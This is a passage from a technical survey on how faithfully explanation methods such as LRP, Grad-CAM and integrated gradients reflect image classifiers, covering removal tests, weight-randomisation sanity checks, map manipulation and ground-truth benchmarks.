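A test that replaces whole regions cannot detect differences inside them. Suppose a 9×9 region has a total relevance of 81. One map puts all of it on a single pixel, and another puts 1 on every pixel. If the test ranks regions by their total, both maps give the region the same rank, and the test replaces all 81 pixels either way. CaffeNet's 4-pixel grid and GoogLeNet's 2-pixel grid both fit inside such a region. The scores in the last table come from images divided into only 25 regions, or about 2,000 pixels each in a standard 224×224 image, so they don't measure whether LRP's fine detail is faithful.

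Removing smaller regions would test finer detail, but it brings back the problem of strange images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the score can fall because information is missing or because a replaced pixel no longer fits its surroundings.

Pixel-level tests also seem to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps did slightly better under remove-and-retrain than the paper's own fine-grained method. The difference disappeared when the researchers blurred their map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a map, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby, also improved the ROAD score in most comparisons.

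Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, but it can average out noise, so part of the improvement may be genuine. With a blurred map, however, the test also removes solid patches instead of scattered pixels, and the contents of a patch are harder to guess from its surroundings. A coarse map can therefore score better than a fine one without being more faithful. Averaging both maps over the same blocks is the simplest precaution here too, and it also removes the grids left by the stride.

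### Scores of different networks

If the test is run on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the network with the larger area doesn't necessarily have the better maps, because the two networks' class scores are on different scales. If one network's score falls from 20 to 14 and another's from 10 to 6, the first has the larger fall in points (6 against 4) and the second the larger fall in per cent (40% against 30%). Even this comparison isn't possible with the published curves, because the 2015 paper plots CaffeNet's area relative to a random order, while the 2017 paper plots GoogLeNet's score as a fraction of the original.

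Even percentages would not be enough, because networks react differently to damaged images. Blücher and colleagues found that one of their two ResNet-50s remained confident when plain patches covered much of the image, while the other did not. The first had trained on heavily altered images and had apparently learned to ignore patches without content. Subtracting the result for a random removal order, or using the symmetric gain, corrects for some of this difference.

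A steep curve can result from a good map or from a network that relies on a small part of the image. If GoogLeNet relies on an animal's face and CaffeNet on its whole body, covering a few regions will lower GoogLeNet's score more, even if both maps are perfectly faithful.

In 2015, Samek and colleagues computed the area at several stages of training one network on CIFAR-10 and found that it rose along with accuracy. They suggest that the area could help to judge a network without labelled images, at least among networks of the same architecture. That restriction is wise, because even within one architecture the class scores may grow during training, and the formula does not correct for that.

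Exchanging maps between GoogLeNet and CaffeNet would avoid the problem of scales, because each comparison would take place within a single network. If each network's score falls faster when pixels are removed in the order of its own map than in the order of the other network's map, the two maps reflect a real difference between the networks. The maps would still need the same resolution.

### LRP in benchmarks since 2025

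*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares LRP with many other methods on 565 ImageNet photographs, after tuning every adjustable method on 50 other photographs. LRP did best at pixel-flipping on both convolutional networks, with the epsilon rule ahead on VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50. An LRP variant also led on a vision transformer. The paper's own new method, a modification of the alpha-beta rule, placed more relevance inside the outlines of objects than any other method, but did worse than LRP at pixel-flipping. This adds to the doubts about judging rules by the relevance inside a box.

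*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested versions of the maps that are guaranteed against small changes to the image. On a ResNet-18, removing the pixels ranked highest by LRP and by RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, caused the steepest first drop, and removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM caused the smallest. For maps drawn at the last layer, the first removal changed the network's answer with most methods, including some that located the object badly. The paper suggests that the grid-like holes may have disrupted the network.

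LRP does not always do best in these tests. *MambaLIFT* (2026) tested VMamba, a newer family of image classifiers, and reports that its own method beat the LRP version designed for such networks when the removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour.

The favourable results come from connected groups. LRP's inventors ran the 2015 test, and the 2024 and 2026 benchmarks come partly from the same Berlin institutions. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the 2026 benchmark did find a rival that was better at locating objects. The tests themselves are a bigger worry. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing removal tests often failed to separate established methods from randomly generated maps. It proposes a new metric whose ranking agreed better with people's preferences in a user study. But those preferences measure plausibility,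 so the study cannot show that the metric is a better test of faithfulness.

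## Tests that randomise the network or manipulate the image

Removal tests damage the image and leave the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the image and replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers to see whether the map changed.

### Random weights from the top down

The test randomises the network's layers in order, from the output layer down to the first, and compares the new map with the original after each step. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. In a related test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

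Adebayo and colleagues tested the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and a combination of the last two. They used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and several small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They did not run LRP and only cited the known match between its epsilon rule and gradient times input.

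The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of this second result to a bug in the code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed. In their own run, randomising the last layer still left the map unchanged, so guided backpropagation did fail, though less completely than the 2018 paper reported.

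The result for gradient times input depends on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute relevance also stayed similar, but the correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Suppose two pixels have values 10 and 1 and gradients 2 and −1, which gives them relevance 20 and −1. With random gradients of −1.5 and 0.5, their relevance becomes −15 and 0.5. The brighter pixel has the larger absolute relevance both times, but it now counts as evidence against the class instead of for it. The signed comparison is fairer for LRP because LRP maps show the sign in colour.

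An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. A person who expects the map for an image of a bird to show the bird's outline would accept either picture.

### Why positive-only maps converge

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 validation images. They compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is calculated from the average, spread and joint variation of two pictures in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures.

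One group of methods, including the positive-only rule, kept an SSIM close to 1 on VGG-16 even when some convolutional layers had random weights. The sign of a whole map sometimes flipped, so the researchers also compared the original with the inverted map and took the higher value.

They then left the weights unchanged and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The same group of methods again had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one photograph, VGG-16's positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical when shown on the same scale, which fits what Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw with a similar pair of classes.

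The reason is mathematical. Each step of the positive-only rule multiplies the relevances of one layer by a matrix. Each column of the matrix lists the shares that one neuron passes to its inputs, so the entries are never negative and each column sums to 1. Suppose one neuron passes on its relevance in the shares (0.7, 0.3) and another in the shares (0.4, 0.6), and several layers in a row have this same matrix. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another with all of it on the second:

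| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The two neurons have 70% of their shares in common, 0.4 on the first input and 0.3 on the second, so each layer reduces the difference to 30% of what it was. After five layers, the map depends little on which class the user chose. It still varies from image to image because the matrices depend on the activations, so a converged map of a cat can look like a cat.

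Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices converges in this way under certain conditions, including that every pair of columns overlaps. In a convolutional layer, distant neurons take their inputs from different patches, so their columns do not overlap and convergence across the image is slower than in a fully connected layer. With 1×1 filters, convergence happens only among the channels at each position.

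Convergence can be measured directly by propagating two sets of random relevances down from a high layer and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. In an experiment with five random sets for each image, every method tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference image, reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999.

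This matters for the first comparison of CaffeNet with GoogLeNet, which used the positive-only rule in all layers above the pixels. Sixt and colleagues tested neither network, but if six layers are enough for convergence, CaffeNet's eight may be too. The differences between the maps would then come mostly from the lower layers, with little influence from the upper layers that combine the evidence into a class. Such differences would be hard to attribute to GoogLeNet's higher accuracy.

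### Which rules escape

Negative shares can prevent convergence. The two-input network from earlier shows how each rule treats a difference between its hidden neurons h₁ and h₂:

| Rule | Shares from h₁ | Shares from h₂ | Factor applied to a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (−1, 2) | 2.5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | (1.36, −0.36) | (−0.67, 1.67) | 2.03 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 3 |
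| Positive-only rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The positive-only rule doesn't reduce the difference here because the two neurons have no shares in common. However, its factor can never be above 1, so it can't restore a difference that an earlier step has reduced. The other rules can enlarge differences but aren't guaranteed to. For example, if x₁ excited both neurons and x₂ inhibited both, the alpha-beta rule would give both the shares (2, −1), and the difference would vanish in one step.

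In practice, the common setting α = 2, β = 1 converged on the large networks. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and Sixt and colleagues describe maps with such large values as rather noisy. The basic rule avoids convergence because it amounts to gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks, but it also has the gradient's noise. The epsilon rule should behave similarly when ε is small. Sixt and colleagues don't report results for the gamma rule, but a large γ brings it close to the positive-only rule, so the risk of convergence should grow with γ.

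DeepLIFT avoided convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass back through the layers. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Composites partly solve the problem. With the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below, randomising the upper weights did change the maps. It mostly made whole areas of the image stronger or weaker, while the details within each area stayed the same. The class can therefore affect which part of a photograph stands out, but has much less effect on which edges stand out there. This is enough to tell a cat from a dog beside it, but is a poor basis for claims about fine details such as eyelids.

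The composites did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. It has only one fully connected layer, which follows an average over the last 7×7 grid, and the 3×3 filters in its last block of layers already mix relevance across most of that grid. GoogLeNet ends in the same way, so a composite may help it less than it helps CaffeNet, which has three fully connected layers.

### Noise and intact lower layers

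Several of LRP's inventors replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They start from two conflicting test results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when the researchers randomised the network's weights. But when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the same methods clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

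Their first explanation is that noise in the maps lowers the similarity score, which makes a method look more sensitive to the weights. Without its small constants, the part of SSIM that compares patterns is 2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²), where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances. Two maps with variance 1 and covariance 0.8 have a similarity of 0.8. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each map doubles the variances but leaves the covariance at 0.8, so the similarity falls to 1.6/4 = 0.4. The method now seems twice as sensitive to the weights, although the maps have as much in common as before, and a method that produced only noise would seem the most sensitive.

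The second explanation is that randomising the network from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose ten activations of 10 and ten of 1 feed into a neuron with random weights, and the strong ones push it up. The chance that the weak ones push it up even more is only about 3%. We should therefore expect some similarity between the maps, and a method can reduce the similarity below that level only by becoming less faithful.

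Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass it. Their conclusion is convincing, but it does not explain the result for a randomly chosen class, which used the trained weights. Some overlap between the maps of two classes is natural, since both depend on the same lower layers, but these maps were almost identical.

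The contradiction they start from may also be less serious than it looks. As in the test with boxes around objects, a map that ignores the class scores nearly as well on ImageNet photographs, but it would not explain why the network answered "cat" instead of "dog".

### Tasks that hide a difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also make a method fail the randomisation test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both be right to highlight it.

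They built tasks in which the trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, each picture joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. In the examples shown, its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of an untrained network highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation had failed a similar kind of test in 2018 but passed this one.

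Yona and Greenfeld did not test LRP, and they compared the maps by eye. The networks they compared could differ in every layer, so a method that ignores the last layer could still pass by responding to what the lower layers had learned. Their result therefore does not refute the narrower finding about upper layers. It does show that a pass or fail on one set of images is weak evidence about others. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome also depends on how one draws the random weights.

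### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise that lowers SSIM. It also randomises from the bottom up, so no trained layers remain below the random ones.

As expected, averaging made the gradient methods look worse but barely changed the results for the positive-only rule. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Binder and colleagues were therefore right that noise distorts the comparison, but removing it reduced the gap by only about a tenth.

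The second version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. Complexity is the entropy of the binned relevance values, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of values in bin i. The score is the relative increase in entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives (2.5 − 2.0)/2.0 = 0.25, and a higher score is better. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best.

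The second version avoids SSIM, but entropy ignores where the values are in the map. If randomising the network moved all the relevance from an animal's face to the grass without changing the values, the result would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map. The second version therefore can't replace a direct comparison of the maps.

These replies have narrowed the case against LRP. Rankings by SSIM are unreliable, and similar maps after partial randomisation do not prove a fault. The criticism that the positive-only rule converges still holds, because the convergence follows from the rule itself and also appears in trained networks. The basic rule does not have this problem, and how much it affects composites depends on the network.

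*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show which information from the input the network used, rather than scoring the inputs. This reading would explain why the maps look sensible even when they don't respond to the upper layers. It would also mean giving up the original definition of relevance as a share of one class's score.

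Researchers still use these tests, but passing them can be misleading. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are what its model "sees". But noise would also produce low similarity. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising layers step by step from the top down or the bottom up gave a correlation of at most 0.30 at every step, but randomising one particular layer on its own left it at 0.92. The same method could therefore look sensitive or almost insensitive to the weights, depending on which version a researcher reported.

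### Shifting every input by a constant

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Adebayo and colleagues cite two 2017 papers, one by Kindermans and colleagues and one by Ghorbani and colleagues, which showed that maps can be manipulated in unintended ways.

One such manipulation adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases so that all activations stay the same. The linear classifier from the beginning had weights 2, 3 and −1, inputs 4, 0 and 1, and a score of 7. Adding 1 to each input gives 5, 1 and 2, and a bias of −4 keeps the score at 10 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 7. The gradient stays the same, but the products of weight and input change from 8, 0 and −1 to 10, 3 and −2. The middle pixel, which had no relevance, now appears as evidence for the class.

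As in any decomposition, the result depends on the zero point. Users rarely choose the zero point for this purpose, and it usually comes from how the training images were prepared.

In LRP, the shift affects only the last step, from the first layer to the pixels, because all the activations above are unchanged. The basic, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules use the pixel values in that step, so their maps can change. The box rule uses each pixel's distance from the ends of its range, which shift with it, so its map stays the same. The w-squared rule and even spreading ignore pixel values, so their maps don't change either. The volcano maps of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet used the box rule at the pixels, so the choice of zero point can't have caused their grids.

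### Changing the map without changing the score

A more serious attack alters the image slightly so that the map changes while the network's output stays nearly the same. Dombrowski and colleagues studied such attacks on several methods, including LRP, in 2019.

The two-input network shows how this can happen. Its neuron h₂ switches off when x₂ falls below x₁. With x₁ = 1, lowering x₂ from 1.01 to 0.99 moves the score only from 5.00 to 5.01, but the maps respond very differently:

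| Rule | Map at x₂ = 1.01 | Map at x₂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (5.00, 0.00) | (6.00, −0.99) |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | (4.27, −0.71) | (4.29, −0.71) |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | (5.73, −0.73) | (5.77, −0.76) |
| Positive-only rule | (4.99, 0.01) | (5.01, 0.00) |

The jump occurs because the basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Just before h₂ switches off, its relevance is only 0.01, but the rule passes on −1 and 1.01. These values disappear from the map when the neuron switches off. The other rules avoid this.

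The positive-only rule, which depends least on the class, is thus among the steadiest when the image changes. Under this rule, no share can exceed the relevance of the neuron it comes from, which prevents such jumps but also keeps differences between classes from growing. The table does not show that the modified rules are safe in a deep network, where an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels at once and search for the change that alters the map most.

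One defence is to average the maps for many noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. If half the copies fall on each side of the switching point, the basic rule gives an average of about (5.5, −0.5) for both versions of the input, and the jump disappears. The certified maps tested on ResNet-18 are guaranteed not to change when the image changes slightly. Neither defence makes a map more faithful, since a map that ignores the upper layers still ignores them after averaging.

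## Tests in which the right answer is known

In removal and randomisation tests, researchers damage the image or the network and judge the map by what happens. They can instead leave both intact and design the task so that they know beforehand which pixels can matter. This tests faithfulness more directly, although the known answers also depend on assumptions.

### Questions about coloured shapes

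Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek designed such a test for *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Each of its 10,000 computer-generated images shows three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A network answers questions about the objects, such as what a tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only the sphere should matter to the answer, so relevance anywhere else counts as an error. The test has 39,761 questions about single objects and 100,000 more complex ones.

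The network processes the image in four convolutional layers, and later layers combine the result with the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the team scored only the maps for these correct answers, using two measures. The first is the share of relevance that falls on the target object. The second is the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on the target, counting as many pixels as the target contains. The average target covers 428 of 16,384 pixels, so a map that ignored the image would score about 0.03 on either measure.

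| Method | Relevance on target | Top pixels on target | Relevance on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive-only rule with box rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, positive-only rule in all layers | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
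| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP's lead depends on the propagation rule. The epsilon rule did very poorly when used in every layer. A composite that used it only in the last three layers did about as well as the best setting or slightly worse.

All the leading methods would probably score lower in ordinary use, because the team chose each method's settings on the same questions that it used for the comparison. Integrated gradients, for example, scored only 0.27 on both measures with a black image as its baseline. The team also tried ten ways of combining the three colour values of a pixel, and the best ones for the first measure squared them. Suppose one pixel on the target has relevance 3 and one elsewhere has relevance 1. The target's share is 75%, but squaring raises it to 90%. Squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the second measure is safer, and LRP leads there too.

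Arras and colleagues present their result as evidence against the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found, in which maps hardly depend on the upper layers. I don't think the two findings conflict, because the maps in this test could depend on the question even if they had converged. The question changes the activations in the later layers, and the shares each neuron passes down depend on those activations. Arras and colleagues also made maps only for the answer the network gave. If the maps for "metal" and "rubber" were identical, both could lie entirely on the sphere and get a perfect score. The experiment shows that LRP can find the object a question is about, but not whether it can show why the network preferred one answer to another.

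Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test of 2018 but comes last here, partly because its maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer has a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers about 334 pixels of the image, while a small object covers 189 on average. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the fraction of Grad-CAM's top pixels on the target rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the gradient's score on those targets.

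The answer key is also valid only if the network solves the task as intended. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and the LRP map marked a small brown cylinder instead of the ball. This map scores zero against the answer key, yet it probably shows correctly which object the network used. Restricting the test to correct answers removes most such cases, but it can't rule out that the network reached a correct answer in an unexpected way, for instance by using an object's shadow, which the answer key counts as background.

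### Grids of photographs

A second kind of test uses ordinary photographs and networks trained on ImageNet. The researcher joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and computes a relevance map for one of the classes. The score is the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the photograph of that class, which is 0.25 for a uniform map.

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, used a version in which two of the four photographs show the target class, so chance is 0.5. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. For LRP they used the box rule at the pixels, the positive-only rule in the other convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers. They found LRP and Grad-CAM consistently reliable, while the maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients hardly depended on the class. The LRP result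 fits the earlier finding that a composite lets the class affect which area of an image stands out.

Relevance on the wrong photograph can be correct. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur of one can raise the score of the other. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removes this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own copy of the final classifier. The other three photographs then cannot affect the score, so any relevance on them is an error.

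Grad-CAM failed this test when the same class appeared in two opposite corners. Only one of the two photographs was connected to the score, but Grad-CAM marked both because it averages slopes over the whole image. Suppose a channel has activation 5 in both corners, and the score's slope with respect to that channel is 0.4 in the connected corner and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 0.1 and multiplies every activation by that average, so both corners get 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own slope correctly gives 2 in the connected corner and 0 in the opposite one.

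Gradient-based methods pass almost automatically because a disconnected photograph has a gradient of zero. The test can therefore expose an error, but it does not check whether the relevance within the connected photograph is in the right place, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

#### LRP on disconnected photographs

The 2022 study did not include LRP. The same three researchers added it in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, using a composite like the one in the mosaic test, with ε = 0.25. LRP led in the later study because of this composite. When they used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers instead, LRP did poorly with values of γ up to 0.01, particularly for maps at the pixel level.

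The researchers attribute this to a rule that favours positive contributions, which preserves the sign of the relevance as it passes down the network. If the relevance at the last convolutional layer is positive over the right photograph and negative over the others, it largely stays that way down to the pixels. The fine map therefore does well because the coarse map did. The researchers note a drawback, that the final map omits negative contributions in the layers between the last convolutional layer and the pixels.

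They also constructed a network in which the positive-only rule fails completely. It has an extra layer with two neurons that add up the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Their effects on the score cancel, so the network's answers don't change. If the connected photograph contributes 5 to a neuron and the two new neurons contribute 95 and −95, the sum is still 5, but the positive-only rule sends 95% of the relevance to photographs that have no effect on the score. Such a network would not arise by accident in training, but it shows how strongly the rule can depend on a network's wiring.

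#### Input, middle and final layers

Grad-CAM users normally draw maps at the last convolutional layer, while users of gradient methods draw them at the input pixels. To separate the effect of the method from that of the layer, Rao and colleagues drew every method's map at the input, at a middle layer and at the last layer. They used VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method for each test.

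On ordinary grids, gradient times input and integrated gradients did poorly when computed at the input pixels, where positive relevance was almost as likely to fall on a wrong photograph as on the right one. At the last layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from being computed at that layer. In the extended study, LRP with the positive-only rule was the exception and scored well at every depth.

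Blurring had a similar effect to moving up the network. On VGG-11, pixel-level integrated gradients blurred with a 257-pixel-wide window did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring can help because large positive and negative values that belong together cancel, leaving their joint contribution. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on the correct photograph have relevance 10 and −8, and two on a wrong one have 5 and −5. The correct photograph has 10 of the 15 points of positive relevance, or 67%. Averaging each pair gives 1 and 0, which raises the correct photograph's share to 100%.

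However, blurring didn't help gradient times input on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation moves some of the evidence into the biases, which gradient times input doesn't capture.

These results do not show that coarse maps are more faithful in general. A map drawn at the last layer accounts for only the few layers above it and does not identify which pixels caused the activations there. The grids also favour coarse maps because each photograph is 224 pixels wide, so a map can misplace relevance by 50 pixels and lose points only near the borders.

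Scoring rules can add to the advantage of coarse maps. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object. If several pixels share that value, the usual software counts a hit when any of them is on the object. A finely detailed map normally has one such pixel, while a map made of large blocks has hundreds or thousands. *Playing the Network Backward* repeated the game with one pixel drawn at random from those with the highest value, which removed most of the advantage of two block-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. The paper also averaged all maps over the same 16×16-pixel cells, which brought the scores of the leading methods closer together. After this averaging, LRP with the gamma rule was in the leading group on ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM and a related method.

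### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tested finer distinctions with a program that draws 50 imaginary bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, and the program can redraw any bird without one of its parts. The training images included incomplete birds, so a missing beak is not a new kind of input for the network, as a grey square covering the beak might be.

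To find out how much each part matters, the researchers remove it and measure the fall in the class score. They then compare the order of these falls with the order of the relevance on the parts:

score = 1/2 + ρ/2

Here ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose removing the five parts lowers the score by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a map gives them relevance 4, 6, 2, 1 and 0. Only the first two are in the wrong order, so ρ is 0.9 and the map scores 0.95.

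Another part of the test checks whether a map depends on the class, a question CLEVR-XAI left open. The researchers choose two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, with no overlap between the pairs. The map for each species should put more relevance on the two parts that species shares with the bird than the map for the other species does.

The study covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The only version of LRP tested was one made for transformers. It had the second-highest overall score, after BagNet, which computes its evidence patch by patch. Hesse and colleagues found that all the methods were weak at ranking the parts. They often identified the important areas but didn't reliably show how important each was. The exact shades of a heatmap are therefore weak evidence of how important each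 part is, although part of the problem may be that no single number per part can describe how the parts work together.

Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM tended to miss important parts here, perhaps because the parts are small, although Grad-CAM had been among the best on the photograph grids. Whether coarse maps do better thus depends largely on the size of the object or part they have to locate. A coarse map may be enough to show which of two animals a network responded to, but not whether it used the beak or the eyes.

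#### From drawings to photographs

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their birds are not fully representative of natural images. They tried textured body parts and real photographs as backgrounds, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. This is reassuring about visual clutter but less so about context, because the backgrounds were unrelated to the species. In real photographs, boats often appear with water and sheep with grass, so the background can help a network identify the object.

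A method that fails on simple drawings can be expected to fail on photographs only if the cause of the failure is also present there. Grad-CAM's averaging step can cause errors with any image, but its trouble with small objects would matter less for a photograph of one large animal. The ranking of methods also changed between networks in the bird study. I would therefore not assume without further tests that LRP's lead on CLEVR-XAI, which was measured on a network with four convolutional layers, also holds for GoogLeNet.

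### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also add a cue to natural photographs. They put a small mark on every training picture of one class. If the trained network stops predicting that class when they remove the mark, a faithful map has to show the mark. The mark resembles the copyright tag on the horse pictures, except that the researchers added it themselves.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that the right answer was known. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, and recommended testing any new method this way before using it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested whether methods mark features as important when they are not, by comparing pairs of models in which the same feature matters to different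 degrees. Some methods made this error more often than others. Without such a comparison, a method that marks every conspicuous object would score well, because it would also mark the planted ones.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and co-authors extended the approach to four kinds of fault: a misleading cue in the training images, wrong labels, layers reset to random weights, and test images unlike the training images. Each fault needs its own test, because a map that reveals a misleading cue may not help find wrong labels.

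All this assumes that the person reading the map knows which fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a later paper by Adebayo and colleagues, drops this assumption. It concludes that explanations have often helped confirm a shortcut that people already suspected, but seem poor at revealing one that nobody expects.

In the VOC photographs, the copyright tag was easy to recognise once a map marked it, but the borders of the aeroplane pictures went unnoticed until Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the maps into groups. The maps contained the information in both cases, so people missed the borders because of how they read the maps. This seriously limits the use of relevance maps as a safety check, since other checks are also likely to miss unexpected shortcuts.

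A planted shortcut can also be used to check measures of faithfulness. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trained a network with a known misleading cue to see whether a user relying on the paper's own measures would choose the explanation method that reveals the cue. Few of the removal and randomisation benchmarks have been checked this way.

### Inputs that cancel noise

In the tests so far, the right answer has been a set of pixels that carry information about the label. But a good classifier may also need an input that carries no information about it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

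Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and a classifier has two inputs. The first is the label plus some change in the lighting, x₁ = y + n. The second records only the lighting, x₂ = n. The second input says nothing about the label, because the lighting is the same for both classes on average. Now consider two images:

| Image | Label y | Lighting n | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
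| Second | −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The first input, x₁, is 4 in both cases, so it cannot separate them on its own. The classifier f = x₁ − x₂ gives the correct label every time, and it is right to give x₂ as much weight as x₁.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a more general version, in which both inputs contain noise and the two noises are correlated. Let c be the correlation and s₁ and s₂ the spreads of the noise. For bell-shaped noise and equally common classes, the best weights are in the ratio

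w₁ : w₂ = 1 : −c·s₁/s₂

The second input gets no weight only if c is zero. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal spreads, its weight is −0.8.

The 2023 paper defines the importance of a feature by its statistical association with the label. By that definition x₂ has no importance, and a method that marks it is wrong. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already turned such data into a benchmark. This view is most convincing when people use maps to learn about the world. For example, a doctor who sees relevance on one region of a brain scan may conclude that the disease is there, when the network was only using that region to correct for the scanner.

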